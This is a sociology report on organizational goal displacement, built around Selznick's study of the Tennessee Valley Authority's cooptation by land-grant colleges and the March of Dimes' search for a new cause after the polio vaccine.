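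Leaders often have reasons to keep their official goals vague, since a general statement can unite supporters who would disagree over a more specific one. Officials lower down cannot act on such a goal until someone translates it into rules, quotas and budgets. Because these are definite and the goal that might correct them is vague, staff usually work towards their quotas rather than the goal.

When a goal is too vague to correct an organization's conduct, dissatisfied clients sometimes can. Merton noted that customers of a private firm can protest effectively by taking their business elsewhere, while people who depend on a public monopoly cannot. At the Greenwich Employment Exchange in London, some unemployed men resented the clerks' impersonal and apparently harsh treatment, but they still had to collect their insurance payments there, so the exchange did not lose them as clients.

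A tangible goal does not prevent displacement. The employment agency Ridgway describes could have counted placements, but the number of interviews became the standard. Displacement seems to depend on how closely what supervisors count follows the organization's purpose. A tangible goal makes a close measure possible, but someone still has to choose it.

Vague goals make displacement harder to prove. A researcher who claims that a character-building charity has lost its purpose must first decide what good character is, and the charity's staff can always answer that their classes build it. Some of the apparent link between vague goals and displacement may therefore come from researchers who judge organizations by their own idea of the goal.

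### Continued work and organized resistance

Rules and measures help explain why an organization's work continues after it has stopped being useful. Staff can process cases and meet quotas without asking what the work is for, so routine can keep the organization going as long as someone funds it.

Merton described one way in which officials preserve such routines without intending to. When a colleague gives a friend special treatment, they are angry at what they see as dishonesty and condemn it as favouritism or graft. Their anger also discourages personal favours, which would break down the impersonal system if they became common.

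Devotion to rules does not explain why an organization would fight its own closure, because if a legislature lawfully abolished an agency, a perfect rule-follower would carry out the closing procedure as carefully as any other. Merton's discussion of loyalty among officials offers another motive. Officials who work together for years, with little competition for promotion, come to share interests and defend them. Merton cites Lowell's account of officials who felt slighted by an incoming elected superior and withheld information from him, so that he made mistakes for which others blamed him. If a superior tried to dominate them, they might send him more documents than he could sign, let alone read. These officials were using procedure to resist their superior rather than following it for its own sake.

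Rule-following also cannot explain the search for a new mission. The leaders of the polio charity had no procedure to follow when the vaccine succeeded, and in searching for a new mission they adapted to changed conditions, which trained incapacity makes difficult. A charity staffed entirely by Merton's ritualists would more likely have kept raising money for polio until its donors lost interest.

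## How the Tennessee Valley Authority's allies reshaped its aims

Philip Selznick, a student of Merton's at Columbia University, described how an organization's allies can displace its goals. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), officials formed an alliance to get their work done and win local support, and their allies then gained a say in what that work would be. This kind of displacement can happen without leaders who live off the organization or clerks who revere its rules.

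Congress created the TVA in May 1933, early in Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, and gave it an unusually broad mission. The agency was to control floods and improve navigation on the Tennessee River, generate electricity, make fertilizer, and help plan the development of a region covering parts of seven states. TIME's *TVA's Triumph* describes a valley of flooded lowlands and eroded hills, with little industry and a poor population suffering from malaria.

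TVA had powerful opponents from the beginning. Private utilities did not want to compete with a government producer of cheap power, and Jo Conn Guild, the president of the Tennessee Electric Power Company, fought the agency in court with the help of the lawyer Wendell Willkie. Senator Kenneth McKellar of Tennessee wanted TVA to hand out its jobs as political favours, but according to TIME, he failed because the agency hired on merit. State and county officials also had reason to be suspicious, since a federal agency charged with planning their region might take over their work.

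The directors responded with a doctrine they called "grass roots" administration. TVA would make its decisions in the valley instead of in Washington, work through existing local institutions where it could, and encourage residents to take part. Selznick did his research in 1942 and 1943, according to *Institutionalization*, the Talking About Organizations podcast's guide to his book. He concluded that the doctrine guided TVA's staff but also protected the agency, because its officials could assure local leaders that they had come to strengthen local institutions. The doctrine did not specify which institutions represented the valley's people, and the directors' choice in agriculture had lasting effects.

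### The agreement with the colleges

TVA had three directors. Arthur Morgan, an engineer, was chairman. David Lilienthal, a lawyer, took charge of electric power, and Harcourt Morgan, no relation to the chairman, took charge of agriculture. Harcourt Morgan had been president of the University of Tennessee since 1919. The university was a land-grant college, one of the state institutions that Congress had supported since 1862 to teach farming and engineering. Each state's land-grant college also ran an extension service, whose agents advised farmers in the counties on better methods.

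In 1934 TVA made an agreement with the Department of Agriculture and the land-grant colleges of the seven valley states instead of hiring its own farm advisers. TVA would make the fertilizer and pay for additional staff, and the colleges would hire the staff and run the programme through their county agents.

The programme relied on demonstration farms. TVA's chemists had developed concentrated phosphate fertilizers, which helped farmers grow grass and legumes that protected the soil. A local farmers' association chose each farm, and the owner paid only the freight on the fertilizer. In return, he followed a conservation plan for the whole farm and kept records so that his neighbours could judge the results.

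This arrangement let TVA work through county agents who already knew the farmers, and avoid the delay and resentment that a rival service would have caused. The colleges were also allied with the American Farm Bureau Federation, a national farmers' organization that had grown up around the county agents and had considerable influence in Congress. Selznick thought that support from these groups helped TVA defend its electricity programme against the utilities.

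The colleges gained money and staff. They also gained influence inside TVA through its Agricultural Relations Department, which recruited many people with a background in the colleges. Selznick found that these officials, whom he called the agriculturists, valued the college system for its own sake and considered it their job to defend it within the agency. When other departments proposed something the colleges would dislike, the agriculturists opposed it in TVA's own meetings, so the colleges did not have to lobby from outside.

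### Formal and informal cooptation

Selznick called this process cooptation. He defined it as absorbing new people into an organization's leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in Betz's 1964 thesis, *Philip Selznick*). An agency that takes on outsiders only for their expertise is therefore not coopting them in Selznick's sense.

Selznick distinguished two forms of cooptation. In formal cooptation, an organization openly gives outsiders a formal role, for example by appointing them to a committee or setting up an association for them. Its leaders do this when they need the public to accept their authority or need an orderly way to reach many people. In informal cooptation, leaders give way to groups powerful enough to damage the organization. They usually do not publicize this, because admitting that a private group shapes public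 policy would weaken their claim to serve everyone.

The county farmers' associations were an example of formal cooptation. Their members chose the demonstration farms and took responsibility for part of the programme, but Selznick found that county agents generally directed the associations. An association could decide which of two neighbours would receive fertilizer, but not whether TVA should lend money to tenants instead. Selznick thought that formal cooptation shares the responsibility for power and its burdens without sharing the power itself.

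TVA's relationship with the colleges was an example of informal cooptation. The public agreement of 1934 only divided up the work, but the colleges also gained influence that it did not mention. The agriculturists' objections could stop a proposal before it reached the board, and a farmer in the valley would have had no way to know.

Later writers have tended to emphasize one form of cooptation or the other. A chapter in *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), subtitled *Building on Selznick's Concepts of Co-Optation and Institutionalization*, is concerned with leaders who invite others to share power while working to preserve their own. This describes TVA's dealings with the farmers' associations well. *New Organizational Leadership*, an article on international economic bodies, takes from Selznick the point that cooptation can shift leadership from one organization to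 another, which better fits the colleges. Officials who invite outsiders in cannot always be sure which will happen, because it depends largely on whether the outsiders could do without them, as the colleges could have done without TVA and the farmers' associations could not.

### What the alliance cost

Poorer farmers were the first to lose out. Running a demonstration farm required secure control of land for several years and enough income to turn part of the land over to grass. Many tenants and sharecroppers, who farmed someone else's land for a share of the crop, had neither. Selznick found that the programme tended to favour more prosperous farmers, who were also the extension services' usual clients.

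Black farmers had still less access. In 1890 Congress allowed states to maintain separate land-grant colleges for Black students, and the southern states did so. TVA made its agreement with the white colleges, and Selznick reported that the Black colleges had no significant role in the programme. Because the directors had decided to work through the valley's established institutions, the programme took on the racial order of those institutions, whatever the directors themselves thought about Black farmers.

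It is harder to say how much of this bias the alliance caused. Demonstration farming would probably have favoured landowners whoever ran it, because it depends on farmers who can afford to experiment. TVA's own staff might not have treated Black farmers equally in the South of the 1930s. But TVA could have chosen other methods, and its partners had little interest in methods designed for tenants.

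Selznick's single case cannot show how common such bias is. *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, an article on public management, tested the idea with performance data from 500 organizations over five years. It reports that outside partners in a public organization's network can push its work towards its more advantaged clients. This supports Selznick's argument about who benefits, but it does not establish whether managers accept the partners' influence because they fear for the organization's survival.

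The alliance also set TVA against other New Deal agencies. The Soil Conservation Service, founded in 1935, sent technicians to farmers and encouraged them to organize soil conservation districts under state law. The colleges regarded it as a competitor to their county agents. TVA's erosion work had much the same purpose as the Service's, but TVA preferred its demonstration farms and did not encourage the districts. According to Selznick, the agriculturists tried to keep the Service out of the valley altogether.

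The Farm Security Administration, established in 1937, lent money to tenants, sharecroppers and other poor farmers and advised them on how to use it. It reached many of the people whom the demonstration programme missed, so it would have been a natural partner for an agency developing a poor region. But the Farm Bureau opposed the Farm Security Administration, and Selznick reported that TVA, under pressure from its agriculturists, declined to recognize it as a partner in the valley. He found it paradoxical that an agency so closely associated with the New Deal should side with the opponents of its fellow agencies.

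Selznick regarded TVA's policy on reservoir land as an especially clear case. TVA had to buy the land each dam would flood, and it could also buy a strip around the shore. At Norris, its first dam, it bought far more than it flooded. Officials concerned with forestry, recreation and conservation wanted TVA to keep the extra land in public ownership to prevent erosion and give the public access to the lakes. The agriculturists wanted TVA to buy as little as possible, leave the rest to private farmers, and give the colleges and local farmers a large say in the use of the land it did own.

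The agriculturists largely prevailed, and TVA moved towards buying only the land its reservoirs required. Buying more could have forced more families off their farms, in a region where dam-building was already displacing thousands of people. The change may therefore have been a good one, but it is still evidence of the alliance's influence, because the colleges' defenders were its main advocates and it reversed a policy that TVA had adopted for conservation.

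### How commitments turn means into constraints

Selznick set out the theory behind this account in a 1948 paper, "Foundations of the Theory of Organization". He accepted that a formal organization is a tool for arranging people and tasks to achieve a stated goal. But the people in it bring their own loyalties, habits and problems to work, and the organization has to come to terms with powerful groups around it. No organization chart can show all of this. Selznick thought that an organization could not function without these informal relations, but that they also constantly caused it trouble.

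Selznick proposed that researchers study organizations as systems that have to maintain themselves. Whatever its goals, he argued, an organization needs security in relation to the forces around it, stable lines of authority and communication, and stable informal relations among its members. It also needs continuity in its policies and in the people who determine them, and a reasonably common view of what it is for. When one of these needs went unmet, he expected members to develop ways of defending the organization, such as cooptation. Critics have disputed whether needs of this kind can explain anything.

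The theory's account of commitments does not depend on these needs. A commitment, in Selznick's sense, is a past choice or alliance that narrows what an organization can later do. Betz summarizes the idea by calling the tools of social action recalcitrant, meaning that they resist the person using them. A county agent, for example, has his own views about what work to do, and so does the college that employs him.

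TVA's farm programme shows how allies can reshape an organization's aims. In 1934 the directors could either build their own service or use the colleges' existing one. Using the colleges' service saved time and won their support. To manage the relationship, TVA hired people with college backgrounds, whom the colleges trusted. These people judged new proposals partly by their effect on the colleges. TVA had fewer alternatives each year, because it had no field staff of its own and more farmers knew its work only through their county agent. When the Soil Conservation Service appeared, TVA's directors could no longer consider cooperation with it purely on its merits, because cooperating would have offended the colleges, on which the whole farm programme now depended.

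In the book, Selznick listed several sources of such commitments. Some come from the organization's own requirements, such as the need to keep delegated work running smoothly. Others come from the background of the staff, from the surrounding society, or from policies that people have come to regard as established. Delegation also creates new interests, as when a department set up to carry out a policy acquires a stake in it. The Agricultural Relations Department is an example of this, and also of the influence of staff background. The exclusion of the Black colleges shows the influence of the surrounding society. Because TVA's commitments came from several sources, replacing a few officials would probably not have removed them.

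Selznick also thought that commitments give an organization its character, much as past choices shape a person's. *Organizational Actors, Character, and Selznick's Theory of Organizations* (2015) develops this idea, arguing that an organization's character reflects its commitments to particular constituencies and guides its leaders' later decisions. If so, commitments can also benefit an organization. An agency that honours its agreements with local institutions can gain a reputation that makes the next agreement easier, even though each agreement limits what the agency can do.

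Commitment differs from the process Michels described, in which German party officials had a personal stake in their party's safety. A TVA engineer who disliked the farm policy might have kept his job whether or not the colleges were satisfied. Commitment also differs from Merton's ritualism, because the directors understood what the alliance was for but had made a bargain that was harder to leave than to enter.

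### Fatalism, and the officials who made the choices

Alvin Gouldner, another sociologist who had studied under Merton, objected to the mood of such theories as much as to their logic. In *Metaphysical Pathos and the Theory of Bureaucracy* (1955), he borrowed the phrase "metaphysical pathos" from the historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy to describe the feelings a theory arouses, which can lead people to accept or reject it whatever the evidence. Gouldner thought that theories of bureaucracy since Weber, including those of Michels and Selznick, had encouraged pessimism and fatalism. He compared many social scientists to morticians, eager to bury people's hopes for democracy when they should have been finding out how to improve its chances.

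Gouldner's objection to Selznick was that a researcher who studies only the constraints on democratic administration will find only constraints. He wanted researchers to give equal attention to the conditions in which members and citizens do gain control. He made a similar point about Michels, arguing that if oligarchy keeps overcoming democracy, people must keep rebuilding democracy, and that their persistence also needs explaining.

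TVA's electricity programme partly supports this objection. TVA sold power through towns and rural cooperatives, which distributed it locally, but its contracts set the prices they could charge, so the agency kept control of the policy that mattered most to it. Working through local institutions therefore did not always mean giving up the aim. Selznick concentrated on agriculture, where the local partners were old, well connected and able to refuse TVA. Many of the electricity distributors were new and relied on TVA for their supply.

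Selznick could reasonably reply that he described tendencies and did not claim that every organization must give way to them. Leaders who know that an alliance will bind them can bargain harder or keep some capacity of their own. In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), published two years after Gouldner's article, he wrote that a leader's work includes defining an organization's purpose and defending its integrity, which would be pointless advice if displacement were inevitable. But Gouldner was right that the 1949 book is much more helpful for recognizing how an agency loses control of its policy than for working out how it might keep it.

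A second objection is that Selznick gave too little weight to struggles among particular people. Colignon (1997), in *Power Plays*, reanalysed TVA's history from its origins in a First World War munitions plant to its position as the country's largest electric utility. He proposed a conflict model in which rivalries within the New Deal, manoeuvres among policy networks and "ruthless domination" shaped the agency. On this view, officials fought over TVA's policies, and the winners' policies survived. Saying that the organization adapted to its environment hides the fact that some of its members wanted a different outcome.

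The history of the board suggests that the colleges' influence might owe as much to a bargain between two directors as to any threat from outside. Arthur Morgan, the chairman, favoured broad regional planning and a less hostile relationship with the utilities, while Lilienthal wanted to fight them. In August 1933 Lilienthal and Harcourt Morgan secured a division of responsibilities that gave each of the three directors great freedom in his own field. The two men could then outvote the chairman. Lilienthal needed Harcourt Morgan's vote on electricity, so he had a strong reason not to interfere in agriculture.

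If Colignon is right, the farm policy reflected what TVA's dominant officials wanted more than what TVA needed, and a different majority might have chosen another policy. Selznick's account leaves room for this, since he named the officials and described their disagreements in detail, particularly over land. He could add that a different board would have faced the same colleges and the same Farm Bureau. The two accounts seem to me to answer different parts of the question. Conflict among the directors helps explain why TVA chose the colleges, and commitment helps explain why it became so difficult to choose anything else.

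### Whether the agency was in danger

Selznick's definition of cooptation requires a threat, and TVA faced one until 1939, because a single court ruling could have ended its power business. Shareholders of the Alabama Power Company sued in 1934 to stop TVA from selling electricity. The Supreme Court ruled for TVA in 1936, but a group of utilities, including Guild's company, then challenged the whole programme as unconstitutional. The Court dismissed their case in 1939, and Guild's company had to sell its assets to TVA.

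The colleges and the Farm Bureau could help or harm TVA mainly in Congress, which controlled its money and could amend its founding act. The colleges could not influence the courts, and the lawsuits had nothing to do with fertilizer. But with the utilities against it, TVA had good reason to avoid making enemies of the farm lobby too. The alliance did not protect TVA from the quarrel among its directors, which "endangered the whole project", according to Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA*. Roosevelt ended the quarrel by removing Arthur Morgan in 1938.

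Two agencies that TVA's agriculturists opposed offer a rough comparison. The Farm Security Administration bypassed the extension services, the Farm Bureau campaigned against it, and Congress abolished it in 1946. The Soil Conservation Service also bypassed them, but it built local support through the soil conservation districts and survived. Offending the colleges that ran the extension services was therefore dangerous, but an agency could survive it. TVA, which also had dams and cheap electricity to offer, might well have survived without the colleges' support.

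Fear for the agency's future plausibly motivated the 1934 agreement, although Harcourt Morgan, who had spent much of his career in the land-grant system, would probably have favoured it anyway. Fear is a much weaker explanation for the policies TVA still followed when Selznick arrived in 1942, three years after the utilities' defeat. The agency was fairly secure by then, but its agriculturists were still defending the colleges against the Soil Conservation Service, and commitment explains this better than fear does.

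### Displacement in an unfinished mission

These changes were goal displacement rather than goal succession. The valley still had eroded farms and poor tenants in 1943, and the directors never announced that TVA had finished its work or taken up a new purpose. Its official goals stayed the same while its operative goals in agriculture and land use moved towards those of its allies. TVA had formed the alliance to improve the valley's farms, but later turned away other agencies with the same aim in order to protect the alliance. The displacement affected only part of TVA, which went on building dams and selling power.

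Harcourt Morgan could have argued that TVA kept to its original goal by working with the colleges. The act of 1933 allowed it to do so, and he sincerely believed that lasting improvement had to come through institutions that farmers already trusted. The change in land policy is harder to defend in this way, because TVA had begun with a different policy and other departments fought to keep it.

In 2026 TVA still supplies electricity to roughly 10 million people in seven states, according to The Independent's *US's largest public utility says it now doesn't want to close two*. It also remains exposed to political pressure. President Trump's shake-up of its leadership prompted rumours of privatization, and in February its newly appointed board voted to keep open two coal plants that TVA had promised to close, according to WKMS's *After Trump's shakeup, TVA board votes to keep coal burning* (2026).

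## How the March of Dimes chose a new cause after the polio vaccine

Unlike the TVA's directors, the leaders of the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis had to decide what their organization would do after finishing its work, and they started thinking about it years in advance. Franklin Roosevelt created the foundation in January 1938 "to lead, direct, and unify the fight" against polio, and picked Basil O'Connor, his friend and former law partner, to run it.

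O'Connor built up a national headquarters and 3,100 county chapters, run almost entirely by volunteers. The foundation gave grants for research on viruses, paid to train physical therapists and doctors, and helped patients pay for their care. Its money came from tens of millions of small gifts, most of which volunteers collected in an annual campaign called the March of Dimes. In 1958 Time's *Medicine* section put the total at $560 million over twenty years. The foundation had spent $34 million of this, about 6 per cent, on the research that produced the polio vaccine. The vaccine was its greatest achievement, but most chapters' everyday work was raising money and helping local families pay for treatment.

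### Planning for an obsolete product

In 1951 Jonas Salk, who held a foundation grant at the University of Pittsburgh, began developing his vaccine. Baghdady and Maddock, who worked from the foundation's archives, report that O'Connor had lunch that year with Melvin Glasser, a child-welfare activist and administrator he had met while running the American Red Cross. O'Connor compared himself to the head of General Motors, whose "automobile is going to be declared obsolete". He invited Glasser to be "in charge of worrying" about the foundation's future, and Glasser joined the staff in 1953. Raymond Barrows, another Red Cross colleague, had become executive director in 1951.

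O'Connor compared the foundation to a car company and polio to one of its models. A car company replaces an outdated model with a new one, so he was assuming that the foundation would carry on. One remark over lunch is weak evidence, but everything he did in the next seven years was consistent with it.

O'Connor was already worrying in 1951, and he and his colleagues were preparing for a loss of income that had not yet begun, since contributions did not peak until 1954. *The March of Dimes Foundation*, a history of the charity, instead says that the organization changed its focus because donations shrank after the vaccine appeared.

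Glasser thought that hundreds of American organizations had changed their function, but that none had first studied what the public cared about and which needs were unmet. In early 1954 he brought in two research groups to do so. The American Institute of Public Opinion, George Gallup's polling firm, asked a national sample of 2,000 people what they knew about the foundation, how much they might support it in work beyond polio, and which other health problems they thought important. It also surveyed chapter leaders and volunteers about why they took part. Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public about why they supported the foundation and how loyal they were to it.

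The researchers concluded that the foundation was the strongest voluntary health organization in the country. They thought it could probably expand into other health programmes if it kept some of its unusual features, such as its middle-class volunteers and its local chapters under a national headquarters.

The survey questions were good for finding out whether the foundation could survive a change of cause, but less useful for deciding whether it should make that change. As Baghdady and Maddock describe them, the surveys did not ask whether the foundation ought to close or whether another organization might do the new work better. Respondents also answered in early 1954, before anyone knew that the vaccine worked and while polio still frightened them. It was easy for them to say then that they would support the foundation in other work, and many who did may have changed their minds once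 their own children were safe.

### Why Sills expected the change to succeed

David Sills's *The Volunteers* (1957) almost certainly drew on the Columbia interviews. A 1958 review of the book in *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine* says that Sills was on the staff of the Columbia bureau, which supported his study together with Gallup's institute. Sklair's *Participation and Movement Orientation* (1965), a thesis on how voluntary associations change, gives Sills's sample as 234, the same as the number of chapter leaders Columbia interviewed.

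The book's evidence came from research that the foundation's leaders had ordered to help them plan, and the findings encouraged them to go ahead. Sills was therefore not forecasting as a detached outsider. If the change succeeded, it would be partly because the leaders had acted on the same information he used to predict it.

Sills began by examining what tied volunteers to the foundation. Sklair reports that he classed 12 per cent as humanitarians, 18 per cent as polio veterans, 28 per cent as good citizens and 42 per cent as joiners. Only the polio veterans had a connection with the disease. Sills also found, as he later recalled in Banton and Sills's *Voluntary Associations*, that most people join an association only after someone urges or invites them. A woman who began collecting dimes because a neighbour asked her could do the same for another disease if the neighbour asked again.

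Volunteers found satisfactions in the work that did not depend on polio. Sills distinguished between volunteers in the permanent chapters, who had the satisfaction of giving a service, and those in the annual March of Dimes campaign, who had the satisfaction of performing a task well. Helping families with hospital bills and running a good fund drive could both be done for another illness.

Many volunteers had also come to admire the foundation for more than its work against polio. Among the joiners, 71 per cent regarded it as a social movement. Sills thought it had introduced new ideas about raising money, caring for patients and sharing responsibility within a community, and that these gave volunteers another reason to take part.

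He therefore predicted that the foundation would adjust successfully to achieving its goal, because its volunteers had already helped to make it "something other than a special purpose association". He thought it would probably adopt a goal that mattered even more to American society than ending polio epidemics. In this report's terms, the foundation's operative goals had already become wider than its official goal, so its members would still have work to do after achieving the official one.

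Sklair rightly objected that Sills described the volunteers' motives without working out how they would make the organization change or stay the same. The four types help to explain why volunteers might remain, but a few people at headquarters picked the new cause, and their reasons need separate evidence. Sills's sample also included only people who were already active in the chapters. The foundation depended just as much on millions of donors who gave a little once a year and had no meetings, friends or duties in it to keep them.

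### How the leaders picked a cause

Glasser used the surveys to draw up 28 criteria for judging proposals. Two of the essential criteria were that the new programme be broader than the polio programme and that it address a health problem that threatened people in every region and social class. Glasser's reason for the second was that such a problem would lend itself to "the strategy of the small gift and the broad base".

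That criterion protected the foundation's method of collecting small gifts from everyone. Before the vaccine, the method had been a means of fighting polio, but now it influenced which disease the foundation would fight. This comes close to the definition of goal displacement. A disease that did severe harm in one region, or mostly among the poor, would have scored badly however great the need.

Glasser could defend the criterion on the grounds that a charity funded by small gifts cannot help people with a disease that few donors will support. All charities work within such limits, and it is sensible to know them in advance. The criterion is stronger evidence of displacement if the leaders rejected a more urgent problem because it didn't suit their method. They did something like this, although the method was only one of their reasons.

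Glasser compiled statistics on disease and disability, especially on problems that national agencies were neglecting. He found 16 areas that urgently needed attention, including birth defects, alcoholism and juvenile delinquency. Members of the public, scientists and health officials sent in suggestions, and several health agencies invited the foundation to take them over.

He then had to put this work aside for about 18 months to help direct the trial of Salk's vaccine, in which, according to the March of Dimes, 1.8 million schoolchildren took part. On April 12, 1955, scientists announced that the vaccine was safe and effective. Reporters asked O'Connor that day what the foundation would do next. Mary Lasker, a campaigner for medical research, recalled in an oral history published by Columbia University Libraries (2006) that he called mental health the greatest single problem facing the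 American people and said the foundation was considering moving into it.

When Glasser resumed planning in late 1955, his short list was geriatrics, mental health, arthritis and birth defects. He wrote a detailed proposal for each, which the foundation's leaders and independent experts reviewed. In November 1956 O'Connor, Barrows and Glasser met in the Bahamas with Thomas Rivers, the medical director who had designed the foundation's virus research, to choose the new cause.

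The foundation's leaders rejected geriatrics, although Glasser had identified it as a huge public health concern. Rivers feared the public would associate the foundation only with old age. O'Connor thought that people would see the work as welfare, that it would not interest the chapters, and that it offered no clear direction for research.

The foundation's leaders also rejected mental health. The foundation could apply little of its existing research to mental illness, which was widespread but poorly defined. They expected the shame surrounding it to make fundraising difficult. They worried that volunteers would have nothing useful to do, since so little was known about promoting mental health. They also feared that staff might be discouraged by working with patients who took years to recover or never did.

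O'Connor had publicly called mental health the country's greatest problem nineteen months earlier, so the size of the need cannot have determined his choice. Lasker, who had urged him to choose mental health, called his decision a great shame because she thought he had the right kind of organization for the job. Some of the leaders' objections were about effectiveness. Money given to a field with no promising research may achieve nothing, and a charity that knows about viruses has no special advantage in treating depression. Other objections, about the chapters' interest and the staff's contentment, concerned keeping the organization together. It is hard to know which objections mattered most, because they all supported the same decision.

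Arthritis and birth defects suited the foundation much better because, like polio, they crippled children and required similar rehabilitation. Rivers told his colleagues that a virus might cause arthritis, so the foundation's researchers could work on it. The group chose both arthritis and birth defects.

They did not tell the public for another twenty months. Early in 1957 hundreds of scientists gathered in New York for a conference in honour of O'Connor's 65th birthday, and Time's *After Polio, What?* asked what would happen to the foundation. Time's *Medicine* section described intense speculation about O'Connor's plans since the vaccine, and reported that just before the announcement in 1958 he sent word that they had been "many years in the making".

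The Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation already worked on one of the diseases the leaders had chosen. It twice suggested a merger to O'Connor, and the two organizations agreed in principle. The arthritis foundation's chapters then refused, citing differences in structure and methods, and asked the polio foundation to stay out of arthritis for a year while talks continued. O'Connor replied that there was plenty left to do and that "individual diseases are not the personal property of individual organizations". He was right, but arthritis was not the best example of the neglected problems Glasser had set out to find, because another national charity was already working on it and asking for time.

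On July 22, 1958, O'Connor announced that the charity would shorten its name to the National Foundation. It would continue its work on polio and add arthritis, birth defects, other viral diseases and disorders of the central nervous system. He said that research would be central to the programme.

### What the change cost

The foundation launched its first campaign under the new name in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where scientists had announced the success of the polio vaccine. Ann Arbor News' *National March Of Dimes Campaign Launched Here* lists two live television programmes, a dinner for about 500 people, scientific talks and a performance by Johnny Cash. A photograph shows an arthritis patient beside two of the foundation's polio "poster children". The foundation used the fundraising method that had worked against polio and added a new disease.

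Contributions to the March of Dimes had reached more than $64 million in 1954 and began to fall sharply once the vaccine succeeded. By 1958 the foundation's revenue was $35 million. It had lost almost half its income before O'Connor announced the new programme, so the programme cannot have caused that loss. O'Connor observed that income had fallen in step with the number of polio cases, because the public had long identified the March of Dimes with polio.

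The new programme did not stop the fall. Its publicity grouped polio, arthritis and birth defects as the "three faces of crippling", but this failed to move people. Many thought arthritis was an inevitable part of old age. Families often kept children with birth defects at home or in institutions, so the public knew little about these conditions, and O'Connor later spoke of "aiming at a hidden target". The planners had turned down mental health partly because shame would make it hard to raise money, but shame had also kept birth defects out of sight, so their choice failed by their own standard.

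The chapters were still paying for the care of people who already had polio. By 1959, chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million. O'Connor had promised that the foundation would keep helping polio patients under the expanded programme, but in 1960 he ended the aid. Many volunteers were distressed, and some chapters still thought of themselves as part of "the Polio Foundation". Headquarters merged chapters to save money, although the chapters resisted, and more volunteers left than the leaders had expected.

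Also in 1960, O'Connor ordered every chapter to send a quarter of its net campaign income to a new research fund at headquarters. He committed the foundation to helping build and run the Salk Institute, a research centre in California. Charles Perrow asked what an organization will give up in order to survive. The foundation gave up helping the people it existed to serve, while it kept paying for research that would justify its future.

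O'Connor could answer that the chapters had no money to continue the aid. He also paid off the $7 million over several years by moving funds from chapters with a surplus to those in debt. A foundation that had announced its closure might have raised even less for these patients, but it would not have had to weigh their needs against a new programme. The leaders had also known of the obligation since at least 1956. At the Bahamas meeting, O'Connor listed "finish polio" first among the foundation's duties to the American people.

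To make up for the foundation's lack of experience with birth defects and arthritis, O'Connor hired William Clark, a rheumatologist, and Virginia Apgar, an anaesthesiologist famous for the Apgar score, a quick test of a newborn baby's health. Clark proposed special centres in teaching hospitals, where doctors from several specialties would treat each patient together. By late 1964 the foundation was supporting 51 centres for birth defects and 27 for arthritis. Hundreds of chapters pooled scarce money to help set them up, because the centres gave them something local and visible to support, as patient aid once had. Apgar travelled the country explaining birth defects to the public, the staff and the volunteers.

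Relations with the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation stayed bad until 1963, when its parent body, an association of rheumatologists, proposed a single national charity for arthritis. O'Connor agreed to give up his own programme if the right organization could be created. This led to the creation of the Arthritis Foundation in 1964, with Clark as its president.

This left the National Foundation with birth defects as its cause, and its 1965 campaign brought the first increase in contributions in ten years. Baghdady and Maddock credit the narrower mission, more public education and better volunteer training. The timing fits, but the campaign came so soon after the change that other explanations are possible. Apgar had already been at work for several years, and the drug thalidomide, which damaged thousands of unborn children, had put birth defects in the newspapers in 1961 and 1962.

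Contributions did not return to their 1954 level, in unadjusted dollars, until the 1980s. Consumer prices had at least tripled by then, so the same amount bought at most a third as much.

Sills thought that events had confirmed his prediction, since in 1967 the foundation was still a successful voluntary health association. He was right that it would survive and find a new goal, which was not obvious in 1957, but less accurate about the part volunteers would play. Many of them were more attached to the polio cause than his types suggested, and the leaders had to train those who stayed for the new mission. "Successful" is also generous for a charity that had lost much of its income and many of its volunteers. The prediction holds if survival alone counts as success, but not if success means keeping the public support that the researchers found in 1954.

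### Self-preservation or sound use

In the terms introduced earlier, the foundation's change of cause was planned survival, with some help from volunteers who stayed for their own satisfactions. The foundation had a director of worrying, and O'Connor and his colleagues planned the change over five years, commissioned surveys for it and left records of their reasons. Peter Blau wrote that achieving a goal creates a strain towards finding new ones, because an organization has to offer its members incentives and justify its existence. His account seems to describe a process that no one in particular has to want, but the foundation is poor evidence that organizations can come to preserve themselves when nobody intends it.

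The foundation's leaders intended it to survive, but that does not tell us why. Tolbert and Hiatt, in *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, discuss the case as part of the tradition that Michels began. They note that by the 1950s the foundation had a full-time administrative staff, long-term contracts for facilities and expertise in managing volunteers, and that it replaced polio with a much broader goal, which was presumably harder to achieve. They think such studies imply, without quite saying so, that leaders' own interest in perpetuating the organization mostly drives these changes.

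Sills, their source for the case, does not support their account. They credit his book with documenting the turn to birth defects, but it was published in 1957, and O'Connor announced the new programme in 1958. Sills's explanation also concerned what volunteers had made of the foundation, not what its officials stood to lose by closing it.

Michels's argument about salaries fits O'Connor badly. O'Connor was a successful lawyer before he led the foundation, so he did not depend on it for a living as German party officials depended on their party. He may well have valued the position for other reasons. He held it until he died in 1972, and he admitted that he had never thought of himself as a "public do-gooder" but had started to enjoy it. Less is known about the paid staff below him, whose jobs were more clearly at risk.

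O'Connor himself argued that it would be "a criminal disservice to the American people" to shut down an organization with so much experience, talent, popularity and scientific knowledge, and such close ties to local communities. His argument holds only if these assets could be transferred to another disease and would go to waste if the foundation closed.

The foundation's research expertise carried over to its new work. In the 1960s it paid for work by Robert Guthrie, who developed a blood test that detects phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, in newborns. Its popularity carried over much less, as the fall in donations showed. People who had trusted the foundation to beat polio were not as eager to pay for its work on arthritis.

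The second assumption is harder to test. Scientists would have looked for other grants, and some volunteers and donors would have gone to other charities. The Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation might have grown faster without a rival. But the March of Dimes could not have handed over its 3,100 working chapters without losing some of their capacity. Birth defects also had no national advocate of comparable size in the 1950s, if Glasser's survey of neglected problems was accurate.

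The opposing view, a rule associated with Peter Drucker, is that managers should disband an organization once its mission is fulfilled and resist the temptation to go on doing good in areas where other institutions are stronger. Joe Maciariello states the rule in the Drucker Institute's *Joe's Journal*, alongside a passage by Drucker on public-service institutions. His main example is the March of Dimes, which he thinks should have celebrated and closed. He asks whether its later work has wasted society's resources. In his view, institutions such as Children's Hospital of Los Angeles have similar missions, are more visible and do more good.

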